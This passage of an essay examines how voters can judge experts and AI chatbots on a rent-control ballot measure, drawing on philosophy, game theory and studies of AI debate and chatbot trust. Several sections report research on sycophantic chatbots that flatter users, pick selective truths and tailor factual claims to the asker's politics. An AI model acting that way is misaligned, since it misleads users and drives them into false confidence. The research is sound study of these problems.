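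Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. A novice can use them without sharing the expert's knowledge, because a statement that only experts can assess (an "esoteric" one) can later become one that anyone can check (an "exoteric" one). Almost nobody today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Similarly, most drivers can't assess a mechanic's diagnosis, but they can tell whether the car starts after the repair. An expert who keeps getting such things right, where there were many ways to be wrong, is unlikely to be guessing. The novice can then extend some trust to the people this expert trained or recommends.

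Rent control offers few such moments, as the dispute over Santa Ana's ordinance shows, so the voter can't easily check the two economists' past predictions. She can test a chatbot on the text of the ordinance, the date of the election and the arithmetic of a 5% increase. A good record on these shows that the chatbot is reliable about things she can look up, but not how well it predicts landlords' behaviour. The record also goes out of date when the company replaces the model. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, people did respond to a chatbot's record when someone showed them the right answers, but no one will do this for the voter.

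Goldman himself calls the outcome "decidedly mixed, a cause for neither elation nor gloom".

### Anderson's public criteria

Anderson (2011) is more hopeful in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*. Democracies base policies on research that most voters cannot assess, which seems to leave a choice between ignoring the research and ignoring the voters. She argues that citizens can avoid this choice if they can judge whom to trust, and that anyone with a high-school education and web access can make that judgment.

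Her criteria cover expertise, honesty and responsibility. She ranks expertise from laypeople, through people with a science degree and researchers in other fields, up to scientists who publish regularly on the subject and those who lead it. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, cherry-picked data and misrepresentation of opponents. Responsible experts answer to their colleagues by submitting work for peer review and by not repeating claims after others have publicly refuted them. In one of her examples, a denier of evolution says that no transitional fossils exist, hears a palaeontologist list a series of fossil whales, and then repeats the claim. A layperson who knows nothing about whales can still see that the denier hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

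The voter then asks whether the trustworthy experts agree. Anderson points her to reviews of the research, surveys of experts, and statements from scientific academies. She should accept a consensus even if a few experts dissent, and suspend judgment if there is no consensus yet.

Anderson tried this out on climate change, using only Wikipedia and the first few results of a Google search. She quickly found a survey in which 97% of climatologists actively publishing on the subject agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. She also found a dissenters' petition with a claimed 31,072 signatories, only 1,400 of whom claimed a doctorate in a field related to climate.

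Rent control is a harder case. The voter can easily find Kholodilin's review, which is the sort of evidence Anderson recommends. But agreement among 12 of 16 studies is weaker than agreement among 97% of climatologists, and a voter who suspends judgment on rental supply still has to vote or leave the question blank. The criteria also apply only to the factual part of the decision because, as Anderson says, scientists have no special expertise in value judgments.

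A chatbot does not belong on Anderson's ladder, because it has no degree and is not accountable to colleagues. It can still help the voter apply Anderson's criteria. If the voter asks it which reviews exist, who wrote them and who paid for them, most of the answer will be exoteric statements that she can confirm by opening a page or two. She is then using the chatbot as an expert in Goldman's weaker sense, which requires much less trust than asking it how to vote.

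Levy accepts that people use criteria like Goldman's and Anderson's, and that they can gain knowledge by doing so, but his main argument against both is that the criteria work only for someone who already trusts roughly the right sources. Consensus is his best example. People who reject mainstream climate science often admit that most climatologists disagree with them, and put this down to groupthink. To answer them, a novice would have to know whether climatologists defer to each other too much. Scientists have to defer to each other constantly, and the right amount differs from field to field, so only someone who knows the field well can tell when deference is excessive. Levy concludes that philosophers should stop looking for criteria that rescue people who trust badly, and try to improve the trust itself.

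Whether this matters to the Redwood City voter depends on what she already thinks of economists. If she has no particular objection to university economists, Anderson's criteria will give her a better-informed view of rental supply in about an hour. If she thinks economists as a profession side with landlords, she will see each additional economist who agrees as another example of that bias, and the criteria won't show her that she is wrong.

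### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

Experts may be even harder for laypeople to identify in some fields than in climate science. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen builds on Goldman's discussion of track records by considering fields where outsiders can't read them. Anyone can test an axe-thrower by pointing to a target, and people can trust aeronautical engineers as a group because planes rarely crash. Particle physics has no test that a layperson could understand, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it has neither a test that outsiders can use nor a link to a field that has one. A person needs some expertise in such a field to recognise its experts.

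Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely islands, and he suspects macroeconomics is one too. He also describes "cognitive swamps", fields that outsiders can check, but only with great difficulty, such as high finance before the mortgage crash. Research on rent control looks more like a swamp. Anyone can look up rents, but estimating what they would have been without the ordinance takes statistical training. This limits Anderson's optimism more than it refutes it, since her demonstration concerned a science with an unusually clear consensus and extensive public documentation.

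Michael Cholbi argued earlier that moral advice is useless, because experts don't need it and novices can't identify who is qualified to give it. Nguyen replies that most people are neither experts nor novices. Almost everyone has some moral competence and can use it to find someone with more. The voter might have a friend who keeps pointing out things she had overlooked, such as the family that will move to the city next year and find no flat. If she sees each time that the friend has a point, she has a reason to trust the friend's judgment beyond her own. She is therefore not a novice on the value part of Measure E, and she can use advice without handing over the decision.

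But we can't rely on experts on an island to correct our errors. Someone whose moral sense is badly off will admire the wrong advisers, who will then confirm and deepen the error, even if everyone is sincere and careful. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. For the same reason, opposing sides can't settle a dispute by appealing to experts. Libertarians and progressives may agree on who counts as an economist, he says, and still pick different economists as the best.

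Chatbots make this trap easier to fall into. When the voter's friend agrees with her about something she has thought through, that is some evidence of the friend's good sense, because the friend could have disagreed. A sycophantic chatbot would have agreed with her whatever she thought, so its agreement is almost no evidence of good judgment (the likelihood ratio is about 1). If she counts it as evidence anyway, she will end up trusting the chatbot for repeating her own views.

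### Judging experts by their conclusions

People seem to judge experts by whether they agree with them. Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman tested this in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011). They showed Americans photographs of supposed authors on climate science, all with strong academic credentials, and asked whether each was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. They varied whether the same author said global warming posed a high or a low risk. They also measured participants' values. "Egalitarian communitarians" favour equality and collective action, while "hierarchical individualists" favour traditional authority and free markets. Anderson quotes these results from a version of the paper.

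| Share who agreed that the author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert | Author says the risk is high | Author says the risk is low |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian communitarians | 89% | 51% |
| Hierarchical individualists | 23% | 86% |

The credentials were the same across the columns, so they can't explain the difference. Changing the author's position shifted hierarchical individualists' answers by 63 percentage points and egalitarian communitarians' by 38. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people on both sides are willing to defer to scientists but form different impressions of what scientists think, because they more readily count someone as an expert when he supports their side. Surveys that measure only whether people trust experts will not detect this tendency.

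It can be reasonable to trust an expert less because of his conclusion. Someone with excellent evidence that the earth is round should think less of a geographer who says it is flat, and Goldman notes that scientists use their own opinions in this way to judge colleagues. But this method requires a well-founded opinion, which a novice by definition lacks. Most of the participants were presumably novices in climate science, yet they judged experts by their own opinions.

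Anderson accepts the finding but distinguishes what citizens can do from what they are disposed to do. Between 2006 and 2010, while climate scientists became more confident, the share of Americans who believed that most scientists think warming is happening fell from 65% to 50%. She blames three things: news reports that set fringe dissenters against mainstream scientists for the sake of balance, Americans' tendency to live among people who share their politics, and the habit that Kahan and colleagues measured. None of these is a lack of information, so a Redwood City tenant who wants Measure E to pass could find Kholodilin's review in a minute and still decide, in good faith, that its author is no expert.

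### Two AI advisers before a lay judge

One proposal is to give novices two AI advisers that argue against each other. AI safety researchers developed this idea, called debate, to help people supervise future AI systems that know more than they do. They hope that a false claim will be harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge who could not find the flaw herself can recognise it once the opposing adviser points it out.

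In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested AI debate on people with strong prior views. They recruited 68 judges online. Half accepted the mainstream science on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against the scientific literature. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how sure they were.

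In the debate condition, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either copy. In the other condition, which the researchers call consultancy, the judge talked to a single copy arguing for an assigned answer, which was correct about half the time. Afterwards the judges answered again. Each condition had 448 sessions.

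| Share of correct judgments, before and after | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Judges with mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Judges with sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about 7 points. Its advantage over the single adviser was large for mainstream judges, but for sceptics it was under 5 points and could be due to chance. Much of the benefit came from helping people who were right to start with keep their answers. Mainstream judges switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of their sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of their debates.

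Debate also left judges with a more realistic idea of how much they knew than a single adviser did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes, so lower is better. A judge who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate, only slightly better than that, and 0.335 after talking to a single adviser, which is worse.

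The comparison makes debate look better than it should, however, because few people would consult a chatbot that was wrong half the time. In the study, judges were correct in about 84% of sessions when the single adviser argued for the truth and in about 37% when it argued for a falsehood. By simple interpolation, an adviser that was right roughly 70% of the time would have matched debate, and a more reliable one would have beaten it. This estimate is rough, since a chatbot defending its own answer might argue differently from one assigned a side. But it suggests that debate is most useful when a person doesn't know whether an adviser is reliable, which is the novice's position.

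Debate helps with Goldman's problem by having an opponent answer each argument, so the novice can look for the dialectical superiority that a single chatbot never has to show. Because both debaters are copies of one model, neither is likely to win on polish alone, which answers part of Levy's objection. But the copies also share whatever errors they learned in training. If both lack a fact or accept a false claim, neither will point this out to the novice.

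Rahman and colleagues also replaced the human judges with AI models. Models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the humans. A voter could in principle let an AI do the judging too, but she would then have to decide whether to trust the AI judge. A later study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), reports a less favourable result for AI judges.

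All this evidence concerns claims that are either true or false. In an earlier experiment, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the instructions to the AI debaters specify that the question "has a single correct answer" and forbid them to concede their own. The voter could reasonably use such a debate to decide whether Measure E would reduce rental housing. She can also run a crude version herself by asking one chatbot for the best case on each side and then for each side's reply, though Rahman and colleagues did not test this. If she had two chatbots debate how she should vote, they might well bring up considerations she had missed. But a debater that may never concede cannot tell her that the other side's values are reasonable too, and researchers have no correct answer to compare her vote with.

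## When advice deserves belief if the adviser's interests are unknown

The judge of a debate between AI advisers can see which side each one is defending, but a voter who asks an ordinary chatbot about Measure E can't see what, if anything, the people behind the chatbot want her to believe. Political scientists, economists and philosophers have built formal models of listeners in her position. These models leave out most of what happens in a real conversation, but they give exact conditions for when a stranger's advice deserves some belief.

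### Shared interests and their substitutes

Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins published one such model in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998). *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004) describes it as a game between two people. A listener has to choose between two options, such as voting yes or no. A speaker tells her that yes is better or worse for her than no, and he can lie. She thinks there is a probability c that he shares her interests, meaning he gains when she chooses well, and a probability k that he knows which vote is better.

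Lupia and McCubbins look for an equilibrium, in which neither person could do better by changing only their own behaviour. Apart from odd cases in which both take "better" to mean "worse", the listener learns something in only one equilibrium, where she believes the speaker. An informed speaker tells the truth if he shares her interests and lies if his interests are opposed to hers, while an uninformed speaker says whatever he thinks will produce the result he prefers. This equilibrium can exist only if the probability that the speaker shares her interests (c) is above one half and the probability that he is informed (k) is above zero.

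Suppose a voter begins at even odds and would lose as much from wrongly voting yes as from wrongly voting no. Let k be the chance that the speaker knows which vote is better for her, and c the chance that he shares her interests. If she expects an uninformed speaker to be right half the time, the chance that the advice is right is kc + (1 − k)/2. If k is 0.8 and c is 0.7, this is 0.56 + 0.10, or 66%, and she should follow the advice. If c is only 0.4, the advice is right 42% of the time, and she should ignore it. Doing the opposite of what he recommends would not help, because an opponent who expected this would start recommending the better vote.

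Outside forces can make advice worth following even when the speaker's interests are doubtful. Without checking, advice from the speaker with a c of 0.4 is right 42% of the time. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a fact-checker replaces his statement with the truth before the voter acts on it. His advice is now right 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.42, or 59%, of the time, so she should follow it even though he is probably an opponent. Any chance of checking above about 14% would be enough. A penalty for lying also works if it would hurt an opponent more than misleading her would benefit him, which is why courts punish perjury. Costly effort helps less. If a landlords' association spends $50,000 on leaflets, the voter learns that the result matters a lot to it, but she still has to work out which result it wants and whether that result would suit her.

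These conditions concern what the listener thinks of the speaker. A speaker can persuade her if she thinks he is informed and on her side, but his advice will help her only if she is right about both.

Lupia and McCubbins tested the model in the laboratory. They paid people $1 for each coin toss they predicted correctly, and another participant advised them. Hidden die rolls decided whether the adviser knew the result and whether he earned money when the predictor was right or when the predictor was wrong. In some rounds the experimenters added penalties, checking or a fee for speaking. Lupia reports that people can choose competently without detailed information in a range of such settings.

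They also surveyed 1,464 people about spending money on more prisons, and told most of them that a talk-show host, either the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed it. Lupia concludes that a host's influence depended on whether people thought he was knowledgeable and usually agreed with them, and that ideology mattered only through these perceptions. But the survey asked about the host's knowledge after giving his position, so some people may have rated his knowledge by whether they liked his position, as the participants in Kahan and colleagues' study of climate experts did.

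### Which conditions a chatbot meets

A chatbot probably meets the knowledge condition in part. It may have the facts about Measure E, but k is the chance that the adviser knows which vote is better for the voter. Which vote is better also depends on her values, which the chatbot has no access to unless she describes them.

Common interests are harder to judge, because several parties can affect the answer. Training may have given the model a habit that nobody intended, such as flattery. The developer might well have a stake in a measure on data centres or AI regulation, even if it has none in a measure on rents. An operator can have a large stake. For example, a landlords' association could put a chatbot on its website with a system prompt telling it to stress the drawbacks of rent control. Visitors might recognise only the name of the well-known model behind it. Governments can put pressure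 on developers through laws and contracts, and some run chatbots themselves. Even Redwood City had an interest in Measure E, because the planned fees would have left the city millions of dollars short each year.

Small doubts about each party add up. Suppose the voter is 85% sure that the AI model's training has not turned the answer against her, and equally sure that the developer, the operator and the government have not. If these risks are independent, the chance that none of them has done so is 0.85⁴, or 52%, which is barely enough to justify believing the advice. This estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because the formal model includes only friends and opponents, and a developer that is indifferent to rents is neither.

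The substitutes for shared interests are weak for chatbots. The voter could check some of the answer, but the studies of clicks and references found that most people rarely do. Journalists and researchers test chatbots too, but a chatbot can word its answers differently for each user, so their tests don't show what it told her. A developer can lose customers or face a lawsuit over false statements, but only if someone notices them, and a one-sided selection of true statements usually carries no penalty. A neighbour who writes the voter a three-page letter about Measure E has shown that he cares about it, but three pages from a chatbot aren't evidence of this kind because they take almost no effort to produce.

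### How much a slightly biased adviser can convey

Most advisers want something a little different from what the listener wants. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such an adviser can convey through what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no penalty and that nobody checks.

Suppose the voter is deciding how much to give the campaign for Measure E, from nothing to $100, and asks a chatbot run by a tenants' union. The right amount is what she would give if she knew everything the union knows, and before asking she considers every amount equally likely to be right. Her loss is the square of the difference between what she gives and the right amount, so large mistakes are much worse than small ones. The union's loss has the same form, except that the union always wants her to give $5 more than the right amount. Both sides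 know this bias, b, which is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The chatbot can't usefully state the exact amount. If she believed the figure, the union would gain by adding $5 to it. She would learn to subtract $5, the union would add $10, and so on until the figures meant nothing. Vaguer answers avoid this problem. In the most informative equilibrium, the chatbot uses one of three answers, each covering a range of amounts, and she gives the middle of that range.

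| Chatbot's answer | Range of the right amount | What she gives |
|---|---|---|
| "Give a little" | $0 to $13.33 | $6.67 |
| "Give a fair amount" | $13.33 to $46.67 | $30 |
| "Give a lot" | $46.67 to $100 | $73.33 |

If the right amount is $13.33, the union wants her to give $18.33. This is $11.67 away from both $6.67 and $30, so the union doesn't mind which of the two answers she gets. If the right amount is $10, "give a fair amount" would lead her to give $30, which is too much even for the union, so it is content with the honest answer.

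The number of answers is limited because each range must be 4b wider than the one below it. Otherwise, the amount the union would like at each boundary would not be halfway between the two neighbouring donations. With N ranges, the total width is N times the width of the narrowest range plus 2N(N − 1)b. The total must be 1, so N answers are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. When b is 0.05, this expression is 0.6 for three answers and 1.2 for four, so at most three answers are possible. When b is 0.25, it is already 1 for two answers, so the chatbot can convey nothing.

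*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses the model as a benchmark for the honesty of language models and lists the ranges for several other biases. The table below converts some of these ranges into dollars and adds the typical size of the voter's mistake (the square root of her average squared error).

| Extra amount the union wants | Most answers that work | Voter's typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 7 | $5.70 |
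| $4 | 4 | $11.50 |
| $5 | 3 | $12.60 |
| $12 | 2 | $18.80 |
| $25 or more | 1 (no information) | $28.90 |

A union that wants just $1 more than the right amount can't tell a citizen exactly what that amount is. But even if the union wants $5 more, its advice cuts her typical mistake by more than half.

Advice that goes against the adviser's interest is also more precise. "Give a little" from the tenants' union narrows the right amount to a range of about $13, while "give a lot" leaves a range of $53. If a landlords' association ran the chatbot, the ranges would be reversed, and praise for the measure would be more informative.

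Voting on Measure E is easier than deciding on a donation, because the voter can only say yes or no. Suppose she should vote yes if the case for the measure, on the same scale, is above 0.5. A union with a bias of 0.05 wants a yes vote whenever the case is above 0.45. If its chatbot recommends whatever the union prefers, she should still follow the recommendation, which will be wrong only when the case is between 0.45 and 0.5, or 5% of the time. Even a bias of 0.25, which made advice about the donation useless, would make the recommendation wrong only 25% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A mildly biased adviser can therefore be quite useful to a voter who asks only how to vote, though not to one who wants to know how strong the case is.

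The result is an upper limit, because there is always another equilibrium in which she ignores the chatbot and the union therefore has no reason to make its answers informative. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such ranges exist, but they supplied a correct proof and the theorem stands.

*Truthful AI Advisors* argues that cheap talk fits AI advisers better than "Bayesian persuasion", a model in which the adviser commits to a rule for answering before learning the facts. A chatbot usually answers after receiving the relevant information, and it can't bind itself to a rule that outsiders have verified. Developers publish rules for their models' behaviour, but the voter can't confirm that the answer she received followed them.

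The cheap-talk model fits less well when the chatbot links to evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which advisers can withhold information but can't lie about it. In those models, a listener can learn a lot from silence. If the union's chatbot could easily have cited studies on rental supply but cites none, the voter should suspect that most of them are unfavourable to the union's position. She can only infer this if she knows such studies exist.

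The model also assumes that the Redwood City voter knows the adviser's bias, which is a more serious problem. She can turn "give a lot" into $73 only because she knows that a tenants' union wants $5 more than it should. If she doesn't know whether tenants or landlords run the chatbot, she can't make the right correction, and correcting in the wrong direction would make her mistake worse.

### How an answer should change trust

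A voter who knows nothing about an adviser's bias can still compare the adviser's answer with what she already believes. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, show how this comparison should change her trust. Their example is a scientist whose measuring instrument may be broken, but the mathematics also applies to a person or a chatbot.

In their model, a source is either completely reliable or completely unreliable. A reliable source affirms every true claim and no false ones. An unreliable source is a randomiser, which affirms any claim with the same probability, a, whether or not it is true. The listener starts with a probability h that the claim is true and a probability r that the source is reliable, and she assumes that the two are independent. If the source affirms the claim, Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising probabilities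 in light of evidence) gives her these new probabilities:

Source is reliable: hr ÷ (hr + a(1 − r))

Claim is true: h(r + a(1 − r)) ÷ (hr + a(1 − r))

Suppose a landlord and a tenant both ask a chatbot whether Measure E would reduce rental housing, and it says yes. Before asking, the landlord thought this 80% likely and the tenant 20%. Both thought the chatbot was 50% likely to be reliable and that an unreliable one would say yes half the time.

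The landlord can imagine 100 chatbots, 50 of them reliable. Given his beliefs, 40 of the reliable ones and 25 of the unreliable ones would say yes. If a chatbot says yes, the chance that it is reliable is therefore 40 in 65, or 62%. Given the tenant's beliefs, only 10 of the reliable chatbots and the same 25 unreliable ones would say yes, so her trust in a chatbot that says yes falls to 10 in 35, or 29%.

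| | Landlord | Tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot | 50% → 62% | 50% → 29% |
| Belief that the measure reduces rental housing | 80% → 92% | 20% → 43% |

The tenant and the landlord have drawn opposite conclusions about the chatbot from the same answer, and neither has made a mistake. The answer has also moved the tenant closer to the landlord's view of rental housing, because she still thinks the chatbot might be reliable. People can therefore move towards an adviser's view even as they come to trust the adviser less.

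The difference in trust carries over to other subjects. If the chatbot next makes an unrelated claim that both consider 50% likely, the landlord's belief should rise to 81% and the tenant's to 64%. They now disagree about a claim they had agreed on, even though both heard the same two statements.

Under the model, the participants in Kahan and colleagues' study also look more reasonable, because someone who is unsure about a source can sensibly trust it more when it agrees with them. But the increase in trust is justified only to the extent that the earlier belief was. If the landlord's 80% confidence came from a campaign leaflet that was wrong, the chatbot's agreement with the leaflet isn't evidence that the chatbot is reliable.

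Agreement raises trust only if h is greater than a, meaning that the listener thinks the claim is more likely to be true than an unreliable source is to affirm it. Suppose the landlord thinks an unreliable chatbot would say yes 90% of the time, because it says yes to almost everything. The chatbot's yes would then lower his trust from 50% to 47%. Users should correct for flattery in this way, but they can do so only if they suspect it.

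### Objections to the randomiser

In the model, a reliable source never errs, so one proven mistake reduces trust to zero. If the chatbot got the date of the election wrong, the voter would have to treat everything else it said as random. Since real chatbots are more reliable on some subjects than on others, she would do better to estimate the chatbot's reliability separately for each subject.

Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects to treating unreliable sources as randomisers. This assumption matters a lot when the voter asks more than once. Bovens and Hartmann give an example in which two favourable reports from one source raise the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to 80%, while one report from each of two independent sources raises it only to 77%. An unreliable source would give a favourable report only 20% of the time, so two favourable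 reports suggest that the source is reliable. An unreliable chatbot, by contrast, may repeat a false claim about rents every time if the claim is in its training text, so the voter learns little by asking again.

The model also leaves out advisers who lie consistently. If a citizen knew that a chatbot was telling her the opposite of the truth about rents, she could still learn from it. But in the model she can only classify it as reliable or random, and if its lies match what she already believes, her trust in it will rise.

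### Advisers that adapt to the listener

Bovens and Hartmann's model does not cover a sycophantic chatbot, whose answer depends on the listener's opinion. In their model, a source affirms a claim either because the claim is true or by chance, whatever the listener thinks. Crawford and Sobel's model has a similar gap, because the adviser's bias does not depend on what the listener believes.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled a chatbot that adapts in this way. In each round of a conversation, a user who reasons perfectly states an opinion. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot mentions one of them at random. A sycophantic one gives whichever response best supports the user's opinion, inventing evidence if necessary.

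A sycophantic chatbot can mislead a voter even if everything it tells her is true. Suppose Measure E would reduce rental housing, but the voter says she thinks it wouldn't. An impartial chatbot would show her evidence for her mistaken view 40% of the time, so over many rounds she would learn the truth. A sycophant choosing between two pieces of evidence shows her one that supports her view whenever it can, which is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%, of the time. If she takes the chatbot to be impartial, she becomes steadily more confident that she is right.

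Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each of several levels of sycophancy, and counted how often users became at least 99% sure of something false. With an impartial chatbot this almost never happened. When the chatbot was sycophantic in every round and could invent evidence, it happened in half the conversations. Even one sycophantic response in ten made it significantly more common. Limiting the chatbot to true statements lowered the rate but did not eliminate the effect of sycophancy.

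Warning users also helped only partly. Chandra and colleagues modelled users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how much. These users were misled far less often, and they easily spotted chatbots that usually flattered them, but milder sycophants still misled some of them. A sycophant that stuck to true statements was more effective at misleading warned users than one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect. In some of these cases, the sycophant misled users only slightly more often than an impartial chatbot did, and the simulated users, unlike real voters, had no other source of information.

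In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a chatbot that generates examples as if the user's guess were true. They prove that if users take these examples for independent evidence, each becomes more confident in their guess, but as a group they get no closer to the truth.

Researchers gave 557 people a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed them further sequences, and after each one they stated their guess and how sure they were. When the sequences came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. With the chatbot's ordinary behaviour, 5.9% did, and their confidence rose about as much as it did with chatbots instructed to be sycophantic. People who guessed "numbers that go up by two" would learn nothing from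 seeing 8, 10, 12, because it fits both their guess and the real rule.

The experiment supports the idea that agreeable examples prevent learning, but less clearly than the proof suggests. Chatbots instructed to contradict people's guesses did not significantly outperform chatbots instructed to confirm them (14.1% against 8.4%). The task was also a number puzzle, which has a right answer and no political stakes.

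The voter can check whether the chatbot tailors its factual claims to the person asking, even if she knows nothing about its interests. She can ask about Measure E in one conversation as a worried tenant and in another as a small landlord, then compare the claims about rental supply. Advice on how to vote could reasonably differ, since the two have different interests, but the factual claims should be the same. If they differ, the chatbot tailored at least one answer to the asker. Matching claims could still be wrong, because the chatbot could make the same error both times.

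## Why people trust or distrust an AI adviser at first

Few people will test a chatbot by asking it the same question in two different ways before believing it. When the Redwood City voter first asks about Measure E, she has no record of the chatbot's past answers on housing, so she has to go by what she can see. She can see that it is a machine, that it writes well, whether it links to sources, and whether it agrees with her. She may also have heard that it leans left, or that the head of the company gave money to a politician she dislikes. Any of these can change how much she trusts the chatbot, but a wrong answer can come with the same cues as a right one.

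### The belief that machines are neutral

In 2008 the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar described a rule of thumb he called the machine heuristic. People who learn that a machine chose or wrote something infer, without examining it, that it is objective and free of ideology. A chatbot's answers about rent control can still reflect the views of the people who trained it and the text it learned from, although the inference has some appeal because a chatbot neither pays nor collects rent.

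If people applied this rule to politics, they would trust a machine more than a human source from the other side. *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,011 Americans. Each saw five pairs of mock Facebook posts with headlines from Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or "AI News", an invented outlet that supposedly published stories without human involvement. Half the participants chose the more trustworthy post in each pair, and the other half chose the one they would rather read.

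| Source of the post | Chosen as more trustworthy | Chosen to read |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan outlet on the participant's side | 64% | 58% |
| "AI News" | 41% | 45% |
| Partisan outlet on the other side | 40% | 42% |

Zoizner and colleagues predicted that people would rate AI News higher than the opposing outlet, but they found no significant difference. The result was the same for divisive subjects, such as immigration, and less divisive ones, such as infrastructure. Even people who generally trust AI rated AI News no better than the opposing outlet.

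Participants may have distrusted AI News partly because nobody had heard of it, but naming AI as the author also made posts from familiar outlets less trusted. Across all posts, trust was 11 percentage points higher when the named author was human rather than AI. However, people scrolling past headlines haven't asked a machine for anything, and most of the British voters in Luettgau and colleagues' survey who had asked chatbots about politics thought the chatbots were neutral. The machine heuristic may therefore matter more among people who use chatbots than among the public as a whole.

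### How slanted people find the answers

Americans who compare chatbots' answers side by side tend to see a slant. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Then 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgments of the answers without knowing which model had written each one (Polarization Research Lab, 2025, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*).

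On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, though Republicans saw a stronger slant. Participants perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they rated close to neutral on average. They rated models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, as the second most slanted, although xAI advertises its commitment to unbiased answers. Participants didn't know which company's model had written each answer, so they were judging the text and not the company's reputation.

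One model from the Chinese company Alibaba generated an answer in favor of abolishing the death penalty because it gives people no second chance. The answer left out victims' families and deterrence, and participants saw it as left-leaning. When Westwood and colleagues instructed models to take a neutral stance, the answers included more of both sides' arguments. Participants found these answers less biased and better, and were more likely to trust them. Polarization Research Lab reports that the instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans.

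The American results don't necessarily contradict the British ones. People asked to compare two answers for slant will look for it, while a voter who sees only one answer has nothing to compare it with. Differences between the two countries may also explain some of the gap.

Perceived slant is the political leaning that users attribute to a chatbot, which may differ from any leaning the chatbot actually has. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that "political bias" is usually defined as a departure from neutrality, but that neutrality has no clear definition in politics. A neutral answer on Measure E might give both campaigns equal space or give more to whichever has better evidence. Hall acknowledged a related limit of his method when he told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea", since an answer that people perceive as neutral can still be wrong.

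The slant also depends on who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) compared six models' answers to 1,540 survey questions with those of ordinary Americans. By default, every model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57% to 63% of the questions, and on 75% to 82% of those that most divided the parties. But the models' answers moved strongly to the right when the person asking was a conservative Republican, and the models that leaned furthest left by default moved most. The paper concludes that the models were adapting to their audience rather than expressing a fixed ideology. This is plausible, but the correlation between default lean and movement rests on only six models, and those furthest to the left also had the most room to move right. Either way, a landlord who mentions that he is a Republican may see less of a left-wing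 slant than participants in Westwood's study did.

### Fluent prose and citations

People tend to believe statements that are easy to read. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found that people more often judged a statement true when its colour stood out clearly from the background. Chatbots' answers are nearly always easy to read. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported that longer explanations also made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

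A confident tone has a similar effect. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a simulated AI search engine. When the AI's answers expressed doubt in the first person, participants were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often, and got more questions right. A voter probably ought to hear similar doubt about how much Measure E would reduce the supply of rental homes. If the chatbot leaves it out, she may conclude from the smooth prose that the matter is settled.

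*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that citations raised trust in a chatbot's answers even when they were random, although citations seem like a better cue because readers can check them. Participants saw answers with no citations, one or five, and some of the citations were random. Trust was lower when participants checked the citations. Those who checked may have noticed that some were irrelevant, or they may have checked because they already had doubts.

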